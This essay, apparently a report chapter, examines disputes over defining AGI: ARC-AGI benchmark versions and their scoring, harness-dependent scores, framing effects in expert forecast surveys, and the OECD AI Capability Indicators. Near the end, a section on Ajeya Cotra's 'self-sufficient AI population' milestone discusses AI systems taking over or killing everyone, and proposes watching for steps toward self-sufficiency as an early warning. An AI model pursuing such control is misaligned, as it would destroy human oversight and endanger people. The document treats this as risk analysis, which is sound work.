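The best AI score on the current test therefore fell from 87.5 percent to about 4 percent in three months, although no AI system had become less capable. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues' *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's approach as finding tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. AI scores on a test designed this way will start low, however capable AI is in general. A reader who treats the score as a measure of how close AI is to AGI will believe that AI became much less capable in March 2025 and again in March 2026.

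The foundation can't have designed ARC-AGI-3 in response to success on ARC-AGI-2, because it ran a public preview of the third version in July and August 2025, before anyone had succeeded on the second. In December, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and that the best refinement system, which repeatedly improves a model's answers, had reached 54 percent. The foundation wrote then that ARC-AGI-2 "remains undefeated".

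The foundation's contest mostly shows the same pattern. Since 2024 it has offered a grand prize for a program that scores 85 percent and whose code the winners make public. The threshold stayed at 85 percent, but in 2025 the foundation switched the contest to ARC-AGI-2, on which that score is much harder to reach. No entrant had come close to 85 percent on the old test, so nobody lost a prize they had earned, but the teams that had reached 53.5 percent had to start again on a harder test.

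On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed the 85 percent threshold on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from Yi-Chia Chen's team, confirms that she won with 91.25 percent, using an open-source system without internet access. The foundation had said earlier in the year that this would be the last contest on ARC-AGI-2.

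Its researchers also argue that the older tests no longer work as intended. AI developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, so that the test no longer contains anything unfamiliar. As evidence, they describe an answer in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated numbers into colours using ARC's own code, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but not how much of its score came from that, and the researchers say the training may have been incidental.

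### ARC-AGI-3

The third version consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover by trial and error how each game works and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people finished each one, not that a typical person would finish them all.

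The score depends on how many moves a system makes. If the human baseline for a stage of a game is h moves and the system takes a, its score for that stage is (h/a)², with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that uses four times as many moves as the baseline scores 6 percent, one that uses twice as many scores 25 percent, and one that matches it scores 100 percent. Halving the number of moves from four times the baseline to twice the baseline therefore adds 19 points, and halving it again adds 75. To limit costs, the foundation also stops a system that has used five times the baseline number of moves. The squared formula is meant to penalise blind guessing, but it also makes steady improvement look like a jump near human level, as did the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised.

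No model reached 1 percent at the launch in March 2026. Two of the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still below 1 percent in an analysis the foundation published in May. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported. In September Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard test software, which lets a model pass written notes to itself from one move to the next. It scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

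Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol's score came from the standard software, with which Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake, and notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's context management even when its reasoning was switched off. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in December with OpenAI's software and 70.3 percent with the standard software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent.

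The foundation's statements before these results were not entirely consistent. Semafor summarised its message in the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and Chollet was reported as saying that rapid gains would be real progress towards AGI. In *ARC-AGI-3*, his team wrote that they wanted to help the public sense how close AI models were to human-level general intelligence. In September, however, the foundation recalled making clear at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

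These statements are consistent if solving the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The foundation made a claim of this kind in September, when it wrote that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard software. But someone who hears that a test shows how close AI is to AGI, and then sees a score of 99.9 percent, will naturally conclude that AI is nearly there. The foundation can reasonably say that it never promised this, but it did encourage people to read the score that way.

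After Astra's result, the foundation called the model a "step-function change" and said it had cleared the bar that ARC-AGI-3 set. It added that the games are small and have fixed rules, unlike the real world, a limitation that was just as true in March. It also volunteered that one of its predictions had failed, which an organisation determined never to concede anything would be unlikely to do. It had expected AI systems to need far more moves than people even when they won, but Astra, with OpenAI's context management, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of stages.

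### Three things that people call goalpost-moving

The ARC Prize Foundation has mostly replaced worn-out tests under a rule it announced in advance. Its researchers write that the gap between AI and human-level intelligence is "definitionally a moving target" and requires new versions of the test as AI improves. They previewed the third test before anyone had beaten the second, and they did not change the old scores. This meets the conditions Aguilera Briones suggested for a sound revision. Across all three versions, they also kept defining AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

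The foundation's rule is weak because it has no stopping point. Chollet's 2024 condition would provide one, since it ends the series when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But the foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 and, according to Faisal, aims it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks either, an AI system's failure won't show a gap between AI and ordinary people, and the foundation will have raised its standard without changing its definition. The foundation may still find inventive tasks that almost anyone can do, as it did with learning unfamiliar games.

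Another is **tightening a definition after a system has met it**. One example is Hu Zhe's essay in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"). Hu compares definitions of AGI from OpenAI, Chollet, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then argues that if Astra had crossed the threshold, people would have stopped disputing it, so the dispute shows that AGI hasn't arrived. None of the four definitions mentions agreement. With this condition added, a system could meet all four and still fail because some people objected.

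A sceptic could also tighten the definition by counting cost. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried. By that measure, Astra is far less efficient than a person. However, the foundation decided before the launch to measure efficiency in moves. A critic who now objects to the cost is moving the goalposts unless they already cared about it before September.

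The opposite of moving the goalposts farther away is loosening a definition so that someone can declare it met. Science News traces how the definition of AGI narrowed from any task a human can do, including making coffee and fixing cars, to any task a human can do at a computer, and then to most of the "economically valuable" ones. Each change made the definition easier to meet, but it is less clear that anyone made these changes in order to claim success. OpenAI's charter already referred to economically valuable work in 2018, when no AI system was close to meeting the definition, and people dropped the physical tasks because robotics had fallen behind.

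The choice of conditions for Astra's score is a better example of loosening. In the spring, the foundation's researchers wrote that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, which is software wrapped around a model to help it with a task. They had found that a harness researchers had built around the public games could raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game, while the model still scored 0 on another. In September, the foundation also began reporting scores that used the AI companies' own context management. The change is defensible because OpenAI's software wasn't built for ARC and the researchers had predicted that good harness ideas would end up in commercial products. The foundation labels both scores, which is the main protection against abuse, but the score that everyone repeated came from the looser condition.

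OpenAI could also choose among several runs. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays a report that a draft given to journalists before the launch listed 98.6 percent instead of 99.9. The foundation's results suggest why. Astra scored 98.6 percent at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9 percent two settings lower, so the published figure was the highest of six scores.

Loosening a test's standard can be harmless if no AI is close to meeting it. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the foundation had switched to roughly the middle player among those who finished, which is easier to match. The best AI score was 0.37 percent before the change and 0.50 percent after it.

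### The fuzzy cloud

All three kinds of change are easier to make when the label is vague. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When researchers popularised the term in the early 2000s, AI systems could recognise postcodes or filter spam, and AGI was a useful name for something far more capable and general. It didn't matter whether people meant a machine that matched humans or surpassed them, or one that could do all tasks or most of them, because every version was a long way off. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

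Toner thinks this would matter less if AI had progressed evenly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, because one system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because AI's abilities are jagged, a system can meet some definitions years before others. Suppose human level is 100 on three abilities, coding, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and long-term memory, and each improves by 10 points a year. One person's definition of AGI requires only coding, another's also requires reasoning, and a third's requires all three. A system that scores 70 on everything will meet all three definitions in three years. One that scores 95, 70 and 20 will meet the first in six months, the second in three years and the third in eight. That gap of seven and a half years hardly matters when AGI is fifty years away, but it becomes the main point of dispute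 when the first definition is six months from being met.

Astra improved enormously on its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, but Live Science reports that it scored no higher on Artificial Analysis's composite index and fell in the rankings on a version of GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks. Chollet defines AGI in terms of learning new skills and OpenAI in terms of economically valuable work, so honest people applying these definitions to the same model may reach different conclusions.

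The disagreement inside OpenAI also suggests vagueness more than a coordinated strategy. Three of its leaders have similar interests in how the public sees the company, yet they gave different answers about AGI within ten days around the launch. According to Hu, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it was 80 percent of the way there, and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

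Vagueness doesn't rule out bad faith, though, and it makes bad faith harder to prove. A commenter on Toner's article suspected that many people bend the definition of AGI because it is useful to claim that AI has already reached it. The best evidence of whether someone has changed their definition is what they said before the result. Chollet had a definition and a test on record, so his later statements can be checked against both. If someone never says in advance what would count as AGI, nobody can show that they changed their definition.

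Toner would replace "AGI" with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She doesn't mind "superintelligence", which is also fuzzy but still far enough away to point in a useful direction. Her milestones are clearer than AGI, but some will become fuzzy as AI approaches them, as OpenAI's automated research intern already has. Any argument would at least be about one ability, so people could look for evidence on the same thing.

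### Whether finer levels help

Finer levels make each dispute less important but disputes more common. Suppose two raters always differ by 5 points on a 100-point scale because they weigh abilities slightly differently. With one cut-off at 50, they will give different labels only when it falls between their scores, about one time in 20. With nine cut-offs, one every 10 points, they will disagree nearly half the time, but people can more easily see that a disagreement over Level 6 or Level 7 is small.

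Finer levels help much less with a jagged system. If one rater gives most weight to novel puzzles and scores a model at 85, and another gives most weight to office work and scores it at 45, a ten-level scale will put their ratings four levels apart. The scale usefully shows their disagreement but can't resolve it, because they disagree about which abilities matter most. Rating each ability separately, as a profile does, would help more, because the raters could then agree on the model's level in each ability and disagree only about how much each ability should count.

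Separate levels for each ability would not prevent all goalpost-moving. Developers would still choose the test conditions, and Astra's 37-point gap on a single test would span more than three levels on a ten-level scale. Anyone publishing such levels would also have to publish the test software, the settings and the date of each rule, as the ARC Prize Foundation now does with its two sets of scores.

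## Expert forecasts of named AI milestones

Disputes over what counts as AGI also affect forecasts, because forecasters must decide what a milestone is before they can predict when AI will reach it. The wording of a question might therefore affect the predicted date as much as the forecaster's knowledge of AI. AI Impacts, the group that measures jumps in years of past progress, has the best evidence on this. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 with almost the same questions, and it words some questions differently for randomly chosen groups.

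### One event, two dates

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the group paid respondents, kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and tested the questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered. Most respondents saw only a random selection of the questions.

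Two of the questions appear to describe the same event. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since an occupation is largely made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

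The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50 percent chance of each milestone. The figures up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a 2026 Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
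|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Each column gives forecasts for the same question, so changes between rounds mostly reflect what researchers learned in that time. The forecast date for the "every task" question moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts in the same row come from the same round, so the gap between them reflects the question. In the 2023 round, that gap was 69 years.

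Forecasts of specific abilities were much steadier. AI Impacts asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay, in both 2022 and 2023, and the forecast dates moved one year earlier on average. Dates twenty or more years away have more room to move, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some forecasts moved in opposite directions. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later, while the date for AI being able to do every task had moved 14 years earlier. Researchers evidently don't forecast that date by adding up their views on particular tasks.

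The published dates also depend on how Grace and colleagues combine the answers. Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. A minority of firm sceptics can push that year back a long way. If three respondents in ten think machines won't do every occupation for thousands of years, the average reaches 50 percent only when the other seven, on average, put the chance at about 71 percent. The gap between the two dates would therefore widen if more people were firm sceptics about occupations than about tasks.

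### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. If the two questions are about the same event, the difference is a framing effect, meaning that a change of presentation changed the answers. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the one about occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of an especially stubborn job may well take the word "every" more seriously. (The largest group of answers named jobs in computing and mathematics, which is the respondents' own line of work.)

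In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two ways respondents may have misread the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or taken "automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, makes the second misreading. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts had told respondents that deployment was not required. If RAND's reviewers missed the mistake, researchers who spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey could easily have made it too.

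AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the result for every task has been far more widely reported, although the survey papers give both results equal prominence. People who follow the news will therefore mostly have heard only that date. The paper suggests, with moderate confidence, pooling the answers to the two questions. That makes sense if both questions measure the same opinion, but if respondents had different events in mind, the pooled date would not be a forecast of either one.

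AI Impacts ran the 2024 round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, so a headline that gives 2042 as researchers' latest estimate reflects what they thought before GPT-5 or any other 2025 model came out. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses, and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey samples from.

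### Anchoring or answering the question

In the classic 1974 anchoring experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel had no bearing on the question, but the median guess was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

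By that standard, the gap between 2047 for "every task" and 2116 for "every occupation" is poor evidence of anchoring. A researcher who thinks that "every occupation" includes plumbing, and that "every task" doesn't, should give a later date for occupations. The wording would change their answer without necessarily distorting their view of how fast AI is improving.

In another, more relevant experiment from the same survey, AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. It asked the other half for the chance of reaching the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so a person with settled views would give consistent answers either way. Yet the group asked for years put the 50 percent point for every task 17 years away, while the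 group asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

Both groups were asked about the same milestone, so the extra 17 years must come from the format. The listed periods may have anchored people by suggesting that 10 to 50 years was the sensible range. People may also be reluctant to give a high probability to something so dramatic, in which case any question that asks for probabilities would produce late dates. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which format is more accurate and give the two equal weight.

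Grace and colleagues also cite an extreme case from a related study, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds for other unlikely events. The examples may have anchored them, but they may also have taught people unused to tiny probabilities how to express one. Grace and colleagues think the effect might be smaller for AI researchers, who are more comfortable with numbers.

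None of these experiments varies the level scheme. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that shows some forecasters Google DeepMind's levels, others OpenAI's, and others no levels, then asks them all the same question about the future. The claim that named levels anchor forecasters therefore appears untested. AI Impacts could test it with little extra work, since its survey already assigns respondents to groups at random.

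### New evidence and new definitions

Other forecasts use other milestones, and their dates cover an even wider range.

| Forecast | Milestone | When people answered | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Every task | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than a top-10-percent professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
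| AI Impacts | Every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its two questions had similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900, so the four-year gap between their dates probably reflects the second question's harder conditions. One of those conditions is a robotics test, according to the RAND report.

The RAND report also says that forecasts on both Metaculus questions fell from 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030. By July 2026, the forecast date for the first general AI system was 2032. The five-year figure is rounded, so the two-year delay is approximate. If the question's resolution criteria stayed the same, a new definition can't have caused the delay. Either forecasters became more cautious during a year of rapid progress, or different people were forecasting.

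The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. Its demanding AGI milestone requires a system to reach the 90th percentile, the cut-off for Expert in Google DeepMind's levels, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, which implies about a 40 percent chance of reaching the milestone by then. An unconditional 50 percent date, the kind AI Impacts reports, would be later.

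The phrase "most of the panel would agree" also means that panel members are forecasting their colleagues' opinions of a label as well as AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with similar wording in another question, about which of several scenarios of slower or faster progress would best match the world in 2030. According to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the result for the rapid scenario as a plain probability. After a critic objected, it changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose that scenario. These claims are very different, because if everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

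In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined more loosely as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. These dates are earlier than those from AI Impacts' last round, but the difference between "a wide range" of tasks and "every task" is only one possible reason, since the Cybernews poll was small and took place almost two years later.

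Rival definitions of AGI measure different things, as Aguilera Briones points out, so it would be a mistake to average the dates in the table or to treat the 70 years between the earliest and the latest as a measure of how much experts disagree about AI. But RAND's researchers find that substantial disagreement remains when people use the same definition and look at the same data. The institute's panel supports this. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the total variation comes from uncertainty within each expert's forecasts and about half from disagreement between experts.

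A forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, openly changed the definition of one of the group's milestones. The milestone is an "automated coder", an AI system able to take over all the coding at a leading AI company. The project defines it partly by a time horizon, which the forecaster cut from three years of human work to one. The table uses METR's figures to estimate roughly how long it would take to reach each requirement, assuming that the time horizon starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a working year has 2,000 hours, and growth is steady.

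| Time horizon required | If it doubles every 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | If it doubles every 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 5.4 years | 2.5 years |
| One working year | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |

The new definition makes the forecast date for the milestone five to ten months earlier, and evidence that progress has sped up makes it two and a half to three years earlier. This calculation is simpler than the project's own model, but anyone can check a revised forecast the same way, by changing the definition and the evidence one at a time. The old and new dates alone don't show how much of the change came from a less demanding definition.

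The definition matters less here than in the AI Impacts surveys because the time horizon is growing so fast. Cutting the requirement by two-thirds removes only about 1.6 doublings. Definitions matter more near the top of a scale with a maximum. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), researchers surveyed at three AI conferences in 2018 saw an even chance that AI could automate 90 percent of human tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years. They expected going from 90 to 99 percent to take as long as reaching 90 percent. A milestone that requires "every" task is at the end of that scale, so a small difference in how strictly people read "every" can move the forecast date by decades.

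### Forecasting a number instead

Forecasters can avoid milestones by predicting the value of a continuous measure on a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has done this for the best 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. By May, the best model had reached 3.1 hours.

For the panel's forecast to be right, the record would have to rise by only a tenth in more than seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the record doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate it would reach around 11 hours by the end of the year, and the forecast would be too low by about 1.7 doublings, or roughly seven months of progress. With a continuous measure, people can see within the year how wrong a forecast is and in which direction. A forecast of high-level machine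 intelligence by 2047 will take decades to check, and even then people may dispute whether the milestone has arrived.

Some experts' continuous forecasts have already proved too cautious. A survey at the end of 2024 asked people to predict the best AI score a year later on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24 percent before 2024 was over, already beating the median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after OpenAI announced o3's score gave much higher forecasts. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so this is a clear case of new evidence changing forecasts.

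The same survey covered RE-Bench, which compares AI systems with people on research engineering tasks. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61. Human experts given eight hours scored 0.66 at the median and 1.22 at the 90th percentile. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance during 2025, and that an AI system had beaten the median expert by May. The human percentiles help readers interpret an AI system's score, and the score still shows how far the system is above or below them.

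Forecasts of a number can be turned into forecasts of a level, but not the reverse. Someone who predicts the time horizon for each of the next five years has also predicted when it will pass one day, one week or one month, so readers can apply whichever cut-off matters to them. A prediction only of when it will pass one month gives little information about the years before then.

Even so, forecasting a number doesn't remove the risk of anchoring. People who start from the current record of just over three hours and adjust too little will forecast something like 3.4 hours. There is no evidence that the panel did this, and its members may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a recent score is at least as obvious an anchor as the name of a level.

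Scoring a forecast also depends on the measure staying the same. METR's new suite raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, a much larger change than the panel expected for the rest of 2026. METR changed its tasks again in November, so whoever scores the panel's forecast will first have to decide which version to use. Changing the definition of AGI causes the same problem, but METR publishes its changes, so forecasters can at least recalculate.

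Some forecasts of continuous measures can't be scored. The researchers in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey thought that AI could already automate 21.5 percent of human tasks in 2018, and expected 40 percent after five years and 60 percent after ten. The first five years have passed, but we can't check whether the figure reached 40 percent because there is no agreed list of human tasks.

The more serious problem with continuous measures is that they are hard to interpret. A minister who hears that the best 80 percent time horizon will be 3.4 hours doesn't know what will happen to jobs or whether to prepare. Grace and colleagues tried a measure closer to what people want to know. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate into the future. For example, an area that covered a fifth of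 the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers gave when asked directly about AI doing every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. But "human level" is also a named milestone, and each researcher had to decide what it meant.

Forecasts of AI use may be easier for non-specialists to understand. Portfolio reports that experts on the institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. An employment ministry could use such a forecast directly, and researchers can check it by surveying workers. But AI use may grow slowly even when the technology improves fast, so these forecasts can't replace forecasts of capability.

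### A milestone that people can picture

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk that AI systems could take over the world, would keep milestones but make them more concrete. Early in 2026, after renewed arguments over whether Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI, she proposed one such milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence: a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans died.

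To reach this milestone, AI systems would have to repair and replace the machines they run on, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and chips, build power plants, and find substitutes as raw materials ran out. Eventually they would need to make scientific discoveries beyond anything people have achieved. A system that wrote brilliant code but couldn't repair an electrical transformer would fail. The definition therefore needs no rule for combining scores across uneven abilities, because whether a system qualifies depends on its weakest essential ability.

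Cotra chose this milestone because she studies the risk of AI killing everyone, and a system that did so before it could sustain itself would destroy itself too. The cut-off marks a real change to the extent that it is tied to this consequence. She still warns against waiting for it before taking precautions, since AI systems might gain control while depending on people for physical work. She also thinks that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" let people agree on the words while imagining very different things. The AI Impacts survey gives some support to this, since its respondents' forecasts varied enormously but only 10 percent thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

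She forecasts that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects many people who believe AGI is already here to find this absurd. She sees this as an advantage because a good milestone should expose such disagreements.

Cotra's milestone is much harder to score than a time horizon because nobody can run the test. A judgement would rest on an argument about what the machines could do without people. Cotra expects a period in which AI systems do most of the research and many robots are at work, while a few people still do jobs that may or may not be essential. During those years, experts could disagree about whether her forecast had come true, much as they now disagree about AGI. The milestone depends on whether companies use AI throughout the supply chain as well as on what AI can do. Cotra accepts this because she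 thinks AI companies and chip makers will automate their own work as soon as they can. Someone who expects them to be slower could agree with her about AI's abilities and still give a much later date.

Self-sufficiency can also come by degrees. Forecasters could predict what share of the work of running a power station or chip factory will be automated by a given year, and check the actual share each year. Cotra suggests something similar for near-term warnings. A current model that tried to take over would have to take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps.

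## The OECD's AI capability indicators for policymakers

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers, such as a minister who can't tell what a time horizon of 3.4 hours means for jobs. It published a beta version in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* in June 2025, after five years of work. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them.

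The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and Level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD says "clear qualitative differences" separate the levels, so they are levels of kind, like OpenAI's, but each scale covers only one ability. The table gives the ratings, which the experts finalised in November 2024.

| Scale | Level | Leading systems | Evidence for the rating |
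|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for half of about 40 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; AIBO, Sony's robot dog | Analysis of well-known systems, few benchmarks |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs that follow explicit rules | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go | Example systems, no comprehensive benchmark |
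| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models | Three benchmarks, compared with general ones |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | 120 applications and 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks, no comprehensive ones for Levels 4 and 5 |
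| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, factory automation | Published research, workshops and interviews |

The vision rating has some of the most detailed evidence. The experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half at Level 2, many at Levels 1 and 3, three at Level 4 and none at Level 5. They rated the field at Level 3 because that was the highest level at which some systems worked robustly, so the published rating is one level above that of the typical application. They also collected opinions on 32 component abilities from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT.

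The OECD says a system needs "most aspects" of a level to be rated at that level. But in explaining how it links test results to the scales, it says AI at a given level can do "all aspects" up to that level. Language models were on the borderline between Levels 2 and 3 for language, so the stricter wording would put them at Level 2. DeepMind's scheme has the same problem with the phrase "most tasks".

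The nine ratings also don't describe any one system. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD blog post about the indicators, reports that language models rated only Level 1 for problem solving, and the OECD considers them typical Level 2 systems for creativity. An official who reads the table as a set of ratings for ChatGPT will therefore overrate it on both scales.

### The language scale from bottom to top

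The language scale combines six dimensions: command of language, modality (such as text or speech), the number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. The OECD describes the scale's levels roughly as follows.

- **Level 1:** The system matches keywords in one language and knows nothing about the world. A simple web search is an example.
- **Level 2:** It produces grammatical language, draws on a single body of text and handles two modalities in the best-resourced languages. Apple's Siri is at the low end of this level.
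- **Level 3:** It reliably gets meanings right, draws on many bodies of text, and shows some logic and social reasoning. Developers can improve it by further training on selected examples.
- **Level 4:** It interprets context, analyses complex subjects with knowledge from across the web, and handles every modality and some languages with little written material.
- **Level 5:** It captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically, learns any language from a small amount of data and never stops learning.

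The OECD begins its case for capability levels by asking whether OpenAI o1's score of 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, means AI is ready for use throughout the economy. An official can't tell from the score. Suppose an education ministry is considering an AI tutor for pupils who speak a minority language. The OECD's scale places languages with little written material at Level 4, so if AI were rated Level 3, the ministry would know to test the tutor in that language before buying it. But it would know this from the description of the levels, and the number 3 alone would be no more useful than the 0.893.

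The OECD's descriptions of the levels can also mislead. Its summary table credits Level 3 systems with "advanced logical and social reasoning ability", but the full scale mentions only some forms of such reasoning, and the commentary below the table says that language models struggle to reason robustly. Someone who reads only the summary could conclude that AI had mastered the reasoning its raters thought was holding it back. The full scale also lists dialogue as a typical Level 4 task, although ChatGPT, at Level 3, was already famous for it.

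Some examples are hard to rank without knowing the theory behind them. On the metacognition scale, a Level 2 assistant does a customer's weekly shopping on a limited budget, choosing between supermarkets and replacing out-of-stock products. A Level 5 assistant finds a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and emails it to someone named Jason. Most officials would probably guess that the shopping is the harder task.

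### How much change fits inside a level

Suppose that each of the six language dimensions has its own level and that "most" means at least four of the six. (The OECD gives no such counting rule.) A system with four dimensions at Level 3 and two at Level 2 rates Level 3. If it then improves by one level on five dimensions, leaving three at Level 4 and three at Level 3, it still rates Level 3. A sixth improvement of the same size raises its rating to Level 4, and that is the only one officials would hear about.

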